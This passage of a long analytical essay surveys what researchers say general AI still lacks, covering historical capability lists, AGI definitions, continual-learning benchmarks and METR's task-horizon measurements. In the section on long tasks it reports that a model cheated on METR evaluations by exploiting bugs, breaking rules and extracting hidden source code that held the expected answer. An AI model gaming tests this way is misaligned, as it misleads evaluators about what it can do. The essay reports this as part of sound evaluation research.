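| A character from one example | Lake and colleagues | For recognition only | Either way | New methods |
| A new word from its definition | Marcus | Sample question | Yes | Transformer, scale, training |
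| Everyday questions | Marcus, Russell | Sample questions | Yes | The same |
| Conversation on a rich topic | Etzioni | No | Yes | The same |
| The SAT, with essays | Etzioni | A reasonable score | Yes | The same |
| Driving | Etzioni | Human level | Either way | Sensors, maps, much driving |
| The work of a doctor | Etzioni | No | Either way | Language models |
| Formulating learning problems | Etzioni | No | Either way | Language models |
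| Discovering actions, managing thought | Russell | No | Either way | Training on long tasks |
| Lasting learning in a changing world | Marcus, Russell | No | No | Notes added to the context |
| Answers people can fully trust | Marcus | No | No | Fewer errors, no guarantee |
| Insight into how a network decides | Marcus | No | No | Partial explanations |

Six of the 15 items have been met, three have not, and six could be judged either way. Frostbite, the characters and driving all have measurable standards, but people disagree about what the standards cover: whether to count the average across games or the Frostbite score, whether recognizing characters is enough, and whether driving in a mapped city counts as driving on the road.

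### Cremer and Whittlestone's map of dependencies

A list does not show which items matter most. *Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, then at Oxford and Cambridge, builds on Etzioni's canaries and sets out three steps for choosing them systematically.

1. Ask experts what current methods cannot do, and turn each limitation into a milestone. Machine-learning researchers should describe the limits of tools they use daily, because nobody has expertise in the road to human-level AI.
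2. Have the experts draw a map, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would help the second.
3. Pick out the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that alone leads to something important. These are the canaries.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as performance at the level of an average adult on the cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts, 14 of them in machine learning or other computer science and the rest in fields such as psychology, philosophy and neuroscience. *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop version, lists the 34 resulting milestones, from grammar and object permanence to conscious perception. A footnote there describes the goal as doing every task better than human workers, which is a much higher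 threshold than matching an average adult.

The workshop version chose two canaries, and the 2021 article added a third:

- Symbol-like representations, which let a system separate the parts of what it perceives and attach reusable labels to them. They expected this to help with grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- Flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, find it again and revise it. They argued, for example, that a system cannot keep learning from changing data unless it can retrieve and alter what it stored before.
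- Positing unobservables, the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or another person's intention.

In "Artificial Canaries", Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge several limits to their method. They drew the map of milestones themselves, without the experts, and call it one of many possible maps. Several milestones may be the same thing under different names, and others may break up into parts. Specialists may overrate their own field, and people outside computing may not know what current systems can do. A wrongly chosen canary, or early warning sign, could draw attention to the wrong research. Even a correct one could speed up AI by pointing researchers towards it, and the gap between a canary and what it unlocks might be too short to use. They write that only tracking the predictions can show how accurate the method is.

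The map can now be partly checked. Grammar, reading comprehension and answering questions about pictures are no longer serious obstacles, and AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. If the map was right, symbol-like representations should have come before these abilities. But researchers still dispute whether language models have such representations, and the best evidence that they do is how well the models handle grammar and mathematics. An observer would therefore have seen the abilities before the warning sign that was supposed to precede them. Flexible memory is also hard to score, because models have it within their context but not beyond it.

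Another weakness is that an advance can arrive long before the progress it enables. Cremer and Whittlestone cite multi-layered learning as a past advance that unlocked fast progress in recognising images and speech. Someone watching for it would have raised the alarm over backpropagation in 1986, but the fast progress came 26 years later because data and computing power were still missing.

### What the record shows about naming gaps

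The critics were usually right about what the systems of their day could not do, but less reliable about what would be needed. Marcus expected general intelligence to require other tools besides deep learning, yet larger networks and more training solved most of the language problems he had raised. He can reply that the transformer was a new component, and that chatbots now run calculators and search engines, which are hand-built tools of the kind he wanted. Both descriptions are accurate, so his forecast about the means is hard to prove wrong.

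These lists are hard to score because they lack thresholds. Kao could calculate how clear the glass had to be for a telephone link, but nobody can yet calculate how much common sense a design for general intelligence needs. List-makers therefore offered sample questions, which a system can answer without having common sense. A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni* made this point about Winograd schemas, whose fixed format makes it easier for researchers to optimize for the score.

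Of the listed items, lasting learning has held up best. Marcus, Russell, and Cremer's experts all named some version of it, and training larger networks has not produced it so far. Their agreement counts for less because the lists were not independent. Marcus drew on Lake and his colleagues for evidence, and Cremer and Whittlestone took their central idea from Etzioni.

Sceptics also wrote most of these lists, and people who thought little was missing have a longer record of being wrong. Etzioni recalled that in the 1950s a program proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work of logic, and enthusiasts thought human-level intelligence was imminent.

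## What do researchers now say general AI lacks?

Most of the older lists named an ability and illustrated it with a few questions. The lists of 2025 and 2026 include test scores, and researchers now argue mainly about how large an advance is needed to close each gap. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) sorts advances into three sizes. "Business-as-usual" engineering improves systems step by step with known methods. A "standard breakthrough" is about as big as the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, which learned to work through a problem at length before answering. A "paradigm shift" reshapes the field, as the transformer did.

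### Four views of the gap

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects present methods to be enough or nearly enough for powerful AI, which he wrote in 2024 could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call people with this view "scaling maximalists" in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The main evidence for this view is the scaling laws, the measured pattern that each doubling of computing power and data has cut a model's prediction errors by a steady fraction. The pattern has held over several orders of magnitude, and nobody has a theory that says where it should stop. Amodei also expects AI that is good at coding and research to help build its successors. But the scaling laws describe how well a model predicts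 text, and nobody can calculate from them which abilities a larger model will have.

People can expect AGI soon and still think that today's systems lack something. In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "a reasonable chance" that within a year companies would build AI much better than humans at almost everything, according to the thezvi blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. If AI systems do much of the research, they may find whatever is still missing.

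Others think that one ordinary breakthrough is missing, and nearly all of them name continual learning. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils who must each leave after one mistake. The teacher can only improve the written instructions for the next pupil, and nobody learns to play that way. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi lists him among the forecasters who revised their dates in November 2026, and says the revisions were towards shorter timelines. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also named memory as a key gap in 2025, and has spoken of perhaps one or two further breakthroughs.

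Patel's view differs little from Amodei's. In August 2025 Amodei suggested that a model could update its weights while it works through its context, and said there were "lots of ideas that are very close to the ideas we have now". He and Patel could agree that models with fixed weights do not keep learning, and still disagree over whether fixing this requires a new component or the next round of engineering.

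Yann LeCun, until late 2025 the chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that programs which predict the next piece of text cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a model of how the world behaves, contact with it through the senses, and the capacity to plan. He wants to train systems on observation instead, by having them predict an abstract summary of what will happen and leave out the unpredictable detail. In 2024 he thought human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 2025 that robots will not learn to use their hands by watching videos, because human dexterity depends on thousands of touch sensors in the skin and nobody has a good way to record what those sensors detect.

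Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, lists about as many gaps as LeCun but considers them less fundamental. In October 2025 he said that AI agents lacked continual learning, could not use a computer well and were not intelligent enough. He thought all of these problems could be solved, and estimated that it would take about ten years.

Finally, some researchers doubt that anyone can yet list what is missing. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 image network and later co-founded OpenAI, said in November 2025 that more scaling would keep improving models but that something important would still be missing. He pointed out that models generalise much worse than people do, but did not say publicly what would fix this. Sarma and colleagues report a more radical version, in which AI is what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its practitioners do not agree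 on what counts as evidence or even on the right questions. If so, more data might settle nothing until somebody reframes the problem. This view is the hardest to test because its holders make no claim about any particular ability. The best support for it comes from the field's history, since the transformer met needs that critics had expected to require quite different tools.

### How the formal lists are made

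*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Gary Marcus is one of its 33 authors, so people who disagree about how to build AGI can agree on how to define it. The paper adapts ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built this theory by factor analysis, which finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well and treats each group as a sign of an underlying ability. Each of the ten counts for 10 per cent of the total score and is divided into narrower skills with sample tasks. People grade the AI by hand, using the best tests available at the time.

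The table gives the scores out of ten for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), and the grade of advance that Khoja and Hiscott think each gap needs. Khoja co-wrote the definition.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points missing | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 | Not discussed |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 | Business as usual |
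| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 | Business as usual |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 | Standard breakthrough |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 | Business as usual |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 | Business as usual |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | 4 | Business as usual |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 | Business as usual |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** | |

Some of these verdicts rest on good evidence. GPT-5 often states false answers with confidence, which lowers its memory retrieval score, but Anthropic's models did this much less often, so known methods can reduce the problem. On a visual IQ test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as text, which suggests that they reason well enough but perceive images poorly. The verdict on intuitive physics has weaker support. In 2025 the best models were hardly better than chance at judging whether a video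 was physically plausible. Khoja and Hiscott still expect routine engineering to help, because general progress tends to improve many abilities at once, while LeCun would say that this ability requires a paradigm shift.

Khoja gives a 50 per cent chance that a company will have released a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a straight line through the two scores reaches 95 in about September 2028. But neither model scored anything for long-term memory storage, which is worth 10 points, and a model with full marks everywhere else would need more than half of those points to pass 95. The forecast therefore implies at least a 50 per cent chance that somebody largely solves continual learning by the end of 2028, which the trend in the total doesn't help to predict.

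*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also lists ten faculties, drawn more widely from psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine them. The system would take secret, independently checked tests in each faculty. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions, producing a profile of the share of people the system beats in each faculty. The paper gives no scores for real systems, because good tests are still lacking for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition.

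The two lists treat workarounds differently. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for compensating for poor memory with a very long context or a search engine, which hides the weakness. Burnell and colleagues measure what a system can do, however it does it, and would normally test it with its built-in tools. An assistant that keeps good notes about its work might therefore do well on memory in their framework, while Hendrycks and colleagues would treat the notes as a sign that the system lacks real memory.

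RAND's list is meant for governments, and Sarma and colleagues define AGI by work: systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They track five things:

- reasoning on unfamiliar problems
- the automation of AI research
- measurable economic benefit
- spending on computing power
- abilities that matter for national security

Each except the last bears on a question forecasters disagree about. Progress on unfamiliar problems, for example, bears on whether present methods can reach AGI. The status column is already unreliable. It lists models as "well below expert level" on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, but another chapter of the same report gives a score of roughly 85 per cent for one model in February 2026. Language models wrote most of the first draft, which people then checked and revised.

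### Human scores and system requirements

Kao and Hockham based their figure of 20 dB/km on the needs of a telephone link, regardless of how close any existing glass came to it. Most targets for AI come from testing people. A human score is the right threshold if AGI simply means matching people, but it does not show how good a system must be to do any particular job.

The human standard is hard to pin down even as a definition. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median in all of them. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the true share is larger, but most people would still not meet this standard. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise say that a score of 100 per cent describes somebody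 highly proficient in everything tested, not a typical graduate.

A requirement can instead be derived from the job, without considering how often people make mistakes. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. To finish half of such tasks, a system must make no more than about one mistake in 1,440 steps, because each step must succeed with probability 0.5^(1/1000), or about 0.9993. If the system catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, one in 144 is enough. As with the fibre and its amplifiers, the threshold depends on the rest of the design, so better checking can make up for a less accurate model.

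Continual learning has no agreed requirement of this kind, but readers of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, have tried to define one. One suggested that AI would transform society well before it learned as efficiently as people, perhaps while it still needed 100 times as much repetition. Another replied that such a system would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task where a person needs five or ten, and about 200 corrections before it dropped a bad habit, so no employer could use it. That reply is convincing for a single assistant, but if 10,000 copies could share what one had learned, the 1,000 demonstrations would be needed only once. How efficient the learning must be therefore depends on how the system will be used.

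Researchers at RAND come closest to stating requirements of this kind. They suggest that governments should revise their assumptions if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they advise against thresholds that trigger automatic responses, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people dispute their significance when AI crosses them. AI has already passed professional examinations without much change in policy.

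### Would closing every gap be enough?

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their list is not exhaustive, and that a system could score 90 per cent and still be crippled by "amnesia". They also compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, which fits badly with their method of adding ten scores. The total put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI, but judged by its weakest ability it had made no progress, since long-term memory storage scored zero in both models. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because strong abilities can make up for some weak ones, but nobody has measured by how much.

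Another problem is that the list comes from factor analysis, which can find only abilities that vary between people. It would miss an ability that every healthy adult has to about the same degree, however much work depends on it. An AI could therefore match people on all ten abilities and still lack something that psychologists never had reason to measure. Burnell and colleagues reduce this risk by also drawing on brain research and studies of patients, who may lack a normally universal ability. They concede, however, that researchers have yet to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work.

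Researchers also leave out some abilities on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch, so their score would stay the same even if Brooks is right about robot hands. They define "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, as a separate milestone that includes physical work. Burnell and colleagues count motor control but leave touch out of their first detailed version.

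Filling one gap can also expose another. A company can test a model with fixed weights once and then release it to everyone. If the weights change with use, the model might lose old skills, pick up errors from its users, or behave differently from one office to another. A reader of Astral Codex Ten added that each firm would need its own copy, and would have to start again whenever the developer released a better model. Developers won't know how serious these problems are until they have a system that keeps learning.

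Long contexts and saved notes are crude substitutes for lasting memory, as gravity was for a motor in Lilienthal's gliders, and they can help researchers find some of the other gaps early. If an agent fails at a three-day job even though its notes contain everything it needs, it lacks something besides memory. This test is less informative when the notes are poor, and it cannot reveal faults that come from changing the model's weights.

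The lists may also be too long. Burnell and colleagues think some parts of human cognition probably do not matter for artificial systems. Several of Alexander's readers doubted that failing a few odd tasks matters if AI can do most office work more cheaply than people. Another replied that an AI that needs people to teach it new tasks could automate 90 per cent of intellectual work and still be unable to improve itself without them. Sarma and colleagues say a system that beats people in 80 per cent of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields make up the other 20 per cent.

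### Would a new paradigm take long?

People who think AGI needs a paradigm shift usually expect it later. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) disputes the inference. Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a time will probably last about as long again. If the present is a random moment in the life of a paradigm that is *a* years old, the chance that it lasts at least another *t* years is

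*a* ÷ (*a* + *t*).

Alexander reasons that because transformers are nine years old, there is an even chance that something equally revolutionary will replace them within nine years, and a 25 per cent chance that it will happen within three. He takes deep learning to be about 16 years old, which gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally big advance within about five years. These dates are close to those of people who think language models are enough for general AI. He adds that companies have already built the computing power a new paradigm would need. This is a good point, because backpropagation had to wait 26 years for enough data and computing power.

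One reader objected that applying a law to a single case is barely better than making the number up. Others defended the estimate as the best anyone can do with so little information. They compared it to waiting for a rare prize in a video game, where the longer the prize fails to appear, the rarer it probably is. The objection is no more evidence for a long wait than for a short one. The formula gives a 25 per cent chance that transformers last another 27 years or more.

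There are two better reasons for caution. The next paradigm may not supply what AGI lacks, and the argument covers only one shift when AGI may need more. The formula gives a 36 per cent chance of an advance on the scale of the transformer within five years (5 ÷ 14). If AGI needs two such advances and researchers pursue them independently, the chance of having both by then is 13 per cent, and for three it is under 5 per cent. The odds therefore depend heavily on whether LeCun's missing items have one solution or several.

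A commenter on the LessWrong essay *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* argued that the success of language models is the only reason to expect AGI soon. If language models stall, the commenter argued, there is no particular reason to expect a better paradigm within five or ten years, since neuroscience has long looked for the brain's method without finding it. That seems too strong, because far more people and money now go into AI than when the transformer appeared, and companies that stop gaining from scale would probably put more of both into new ideas. Sarma and colleagues describe a more serious possibility, that present systems cannot make the conceptual leap needed to invent their successors. People would then have to make it, and the pace of AI-assisted engineering would be a poor guide to how long that would take.

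Alexander's forecast is more cautious than his argument might suggest. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He thinks it might come later partly because AI could need a kind of continual learning that saved notes cannot replace.

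## Are those gaps near to being closed?

Researchers often say AI lacks four abilities that people have: continual learning, reliable work on long tasks, learning unfamiliar tasks, and seeing and acting in the physical world. The human brain shows that all four are physically possible, and nobody knows of a physical limit just above the human level. But people had these abilities for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a computer, so the brain's example doesn't help predict when machines will have them.

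The remaining signs are a measured performance gap, an improving trend and several independent routes. For AI, the first two depend on test scores, which are weaker evidence than measurements of signal loss in fibre. A fibre that loses 17 dB/km will lose about as much on any telephone route, but a model that solves one set of puzzles may fail on the next. Sarma and colleagues note that the best models often get nearly full marks on leading benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, within two years. Researchers have also found test material in models' training data. The gap can therefore narrow because the component is arriving, or only because developers have mastered the test.

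### Why fixed weights limit learning

A model with fixed weights can use new information only while it is in the model's context, and on a long job the context fills up, so the software around the model has to drop or summarise the earlier part. Even with good notes, the model reads them with the same weights, so practice does not make it quicker or more skilful. *Continual Learning*, a blog post by chrhenning, distinguishes memory, which stores an experience, from continual learning, which also changes how the system handles the next one. A household robot could keep a log of which plants it watered last week, but the log would not make it better at looking after plants.

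The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it, but a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so a change that improves one answer can spoil others. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), researchers showed in 1989 that training a network on one thing after another could overwrite what it had learned first, an effect now called catastrophic forgetting. Developers largely avoid it by training on a mixture of all their material and then freezing the weights. An agent that learns from its work cannot easily do the same, because its experience arrives one job at a time.

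In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero out of ten for long-term memory storage, the same score as GPT-4. Their test covers memory for associations (such as applying a user's correction unprompted in later conversations), meaning (the gist of a story or film) and exact wording (repeating a short sequence after a delay).

chrhenning concludes from the two zeros that continual learning has no trajectory to extrapolate, so any confident date for AGI is an illusion. Nobody can extend a trend from two zeros, but a forecaster can still estimate the yearly chance of a breakthrough, and the record for superconductors was flat just before it jumped. The two zeros are also weak evidence that nothing has improved, because the score cannot register progress too small to earn the first mark.

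### What the newer tests measure

Three benchmarks published in 2026 measure learning from experience more precisely. They test agents, which combine a model with a harness, the software that supplies the model's context, carries out its actions and keeps its notes. The model's weights stayed frozen in all three.

In June, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran agents through series of related problems, once with their earlier experience and once with a fresh start on every problem. In one of the six tasks, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have obscure names. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores more the fewer it needs. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The measure of learning is the gain,

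(score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without),

which is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivered.

The best result was a gain of 25.4 per cent, give or take 3.6 points, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context. The same model gained 18.2 per cent when it kept a notepad instead. A more elaborate system, which maintained a playbook of lessons for GPT-5.4, gained 8.6 per cent and cost about twice as much to run as the best one. Sonnet learned most in forecasting sales and mapping radio channels, and almost nothing in poker, a software project or a series of medical studies. Asawa and colleagues also found that agents often kept early false beliefs after feedback had contradicted them.

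The scale ends at a perfect score, not a human one, so a gain of 25 per cent does not mean that the agent is a quarter of the way to learning like a person. Even an ideal learner could not reach 100 per cent. In the radio task, for example, the score includes channels that are almost silent for the first 30 of the 90 scans, which no learner could report before they appear.

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, is closer to office work. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, and each task has five assignments that build on one another. In one, the agent looks after the design of a computer chip: it compares two versions, diagnoses a bug, adapts the repair, gets the design through a security review and writes a notice for customers. An agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next, and passing means satisfying every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average.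 The best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7 per cent of the 600 assignments when it could revise failed work once. It completed 28 of the 120 tasks, or 23.3 per cent.

That low figure does not by itself show poor learning, because finishing a ladder requires five passes. An agent that learned nothing and had a steady 75 per cent chance of passing each assignment would finish about as many ladders (0.75⁵, or 24 per cent). Opus 5 passed 86 per cent of the first assignments and between 66 and 85 per cent of the later ones it reached. Later assignments have longer checklists, so the decline may conceal some learning. The exam's designers point out that isolating what an agent has learned would take a second run with its memory wiped before each task.

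Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, made that comparison in November using machine-learning problems with a 30-minute limit on each. A quarter of the way through, agents that remembered earlier problems led fresh copies of themselves by an average of 24 points out of 100. At the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Experience helped the agents find good solutions sooner, but the fresh copies usually caught up. In a further experiment, agents received relevant lessons, shuffled lessons or none. Relevant lessons changed how they started and searched, but did not consistently improve the final result. Qin and colleagues conclude that retaining experience and using it well are separate abilities.

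Another explanation is that the problems left little to learn. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 scored about 80 out of 100 from a fresh start, so there may have been little besides speed for experience to improve. More encouragingly, on the artificial problems, which shared a hidden structure, four of the five agents had a bigger lead on every later problem than on the first. But those series were only five problems long, and the team ran each comparison once, apart from three repeats with GPT-5.6 Sol.

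None of these benchmarks shows a trend yet, because each has only one round of results. Comparing older and newer models within a round does not help much either. In the test by Qin and colleagues, experience raised Sonnet 4.6's search score by 20.9 points and the newer Opus 5's by only 7.5, but a stronger model may need less help. Better evidence that continual learning is arriving would be an agent whose lead over a fresh copy keeps growing for weeks without losing its old skills. No test described here runs nearly that long.

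### Are the four routes independent?

Developers are trying at least four ways to make learning last. Some lengthen the context so the model can use more of the agent's history. Some have the harness save notes in external memory files and fetch the relevant ones later. Others update the weights while the model is in use, or design new architectures in which some parts change quickly and others slowly.

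In *Continual Learning Bench*, a long context worked better than notes as long as the history fit, perhaps because a summary written early leaves out details that matter later. But each series has only tens of problems, and months of work would not fit in any current context. Asawa and colleagues did not test methods that update weights.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) compared updating an agent's weights with relying on its context. The system trains the weights in the background while the agent works, and it reuses records of past attempts to learn more from each one. The agent applied its learning to later situations better than one that relied on its context, and it forgot less. The result is promising, but it comes from a single adversarial task, so it doesn't yet show which method is better in general.

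A model can also change weights directly, without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes two such experiments from November. At MIT, GPT-6 Astra altered 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, the edit repaired a known fault, and the models that Astra examined were thousands of times smaller than Astra. In the other experiment, by a team from Illinois and five other universities, a model with 27 billion weights edited itself. The best edit raised its score from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on 490 problems it had not seen. Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not build up, and three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. Small, precise edits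 might avoid catastrophic forgetting, but neither experiment tested whether a model could remember one job and do the next one better.

The most developed new architecture comes from Google. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* summarises the "sleep" method that Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni presented on 27 October. While awake, the model holds new information in fast short-term memory. During sleep, it takes no input and works in two stages:

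1. It activates small groups of unused weights and trains them to reproduce what the short-term memory holds, so the new knowledge gets its own space and does not overwrite the old. It then clears the short-term memory.
2. It "dreams", generating practice examples that mix knowledge from different fields, keeps the useful ones and trains on them.

Google's researchers had the model learn to translate one new language after another. With ordinary training or learning from the context, it forgot earlier languages, while the sleeping model lost almost nothing. The sleeping model also absorbed facts from documents better than earlier methods did. This is the best evidence so far that new knowledge can enter the weights without destroying the old. But translation and recall are much narrower than learning a job, and the mathematics test used a model with only 8 billion weights.

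The chance that at least one of these four routes works is lower than their number suggests, because they share assumptions. Longer contexts and memory files both assume that a frozen model can turn what it reads into better work, which the results on relevant lessons put in doubt. Updating weights and building new architectures both assume that a model can absorb new knowledge without losing old skills, and without engineers checking each change. If each route had a 20 per cent chance of success by some date, four independent routes would give a 59 per cent chance that at least one worked. If the two routes in each pair succeeded or failed together, the chance would be only 36 per cent.

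All four routes also depend on the agent's ability to judge which lessons are true. An agent that clings to a false belief in its notes could also write it into its weights, where people would find it harder to spot and remove. If this judgement turns out to be the main obstacle, all four routes will stall.

Continual learning in late 2026 resembles optical fibre in 1966 more than in 1969. Researchers have good reasons to expect success, but nobody has demonstrated a method that performs well enough. Unlike Kao, they also have no agreed figure for how well a method must perform.

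### Reliable work on long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which may be much less.

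METR measured a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5 in 2025. The horizon reached about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March. METR has since revised some recent values down by up to 20 per cent, a small change compared with the rise of more than 200-fold. The horizon has lately doubled about every four months.

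METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using then. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs tasks long enough for the model to fail about half of them. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, one or two results can move the estimate by many hours. The uncertainty was already large at shorter lengths. METR's late-2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under 2 hours to over 20.

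Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for work that people rely on. At 80 per cent success, METR put Opus 4.5's horizon at only 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 32 minutes at 80 per cent, although its 50 per cent horizon was shorter than Opus 4.5's, at 2 hours 42 minutes, so the model that does better on long tasks is not always the more reliable one.

A forecast depends heavily on the success rate it requires. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026 and doubling every four months, the 50 per cent horizon would reach a threshold of one working month, about 167 hours, in a little over a year. The 80 per cent horizon would take more than two years if it is about a tenth as long, as it was for Opus 4.5, and grows at the same rate. That rate is a reasonable assumption, because the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80 per cent horizon was doubling about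 every 4.2 months. The larger doubt is whether the tasks represent real work.

Some models have raised their scores by cheating, which does not show that they can do the work. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. The model exploited bugs or broke the rules more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

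METR has since changed its tests. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a set of conceptual arguments and a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that measurement is becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR's staff rated none of the evaluations models designed for them as useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

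Newsroom America offers a likely reason. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. This is easy in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but hard where success is vague or takes months to appear, as with choosing a research direction. Most of the improvement may therefore depend on a single method that works less well where people would want to delegate more.

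*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), published in November, also suggests a gap between tests and work. The best model scored 12 per cent on its benchmark of long professional tasks. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish report on the results, names that model as Claude Opus 5.5 and gives 9.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Every model scored zero in law. The agents had up to eight hours per task and sometimes had to search thousands of files for what they needed. The result does not directly contradict a 16-hour horizon, because the eight hours limited the agent's time and did not estimate how long a person would take. Safety filters also lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so 12 per cent probably understates what the best models can do.

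People still often step in when companies use these systems. Help Net Security reported in September that, by OpenAI's own figures, people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. Anthropic said the same month that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its model research. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision, according to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

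Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the companies' internal data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real tasks that AI can do. He writes that between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed with 80 per cent success in real use grew far more slowly than extensions of METR's chart predicted. This evidence bears more directly on the question than any benchmark, but it covers only a few months and includes hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company has published less.

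The evidence from Anthropic seems to point the other way. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises an investigation in which METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. Both findings can be true, because a company's models can improve quickly on an index of capabilities while people still have to correct them in long, messy jobs. Anthropic had METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks redacted, so outsiders cannot check how long the acceleration is likely to last.

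The shrinking gap shows that the missing component is arriving for work that a program can check, because companies now use these systems for such work. But the same trend could continue for years without supplying what is missing for work that depends on judgment.

### Learning unfamiliar tasks

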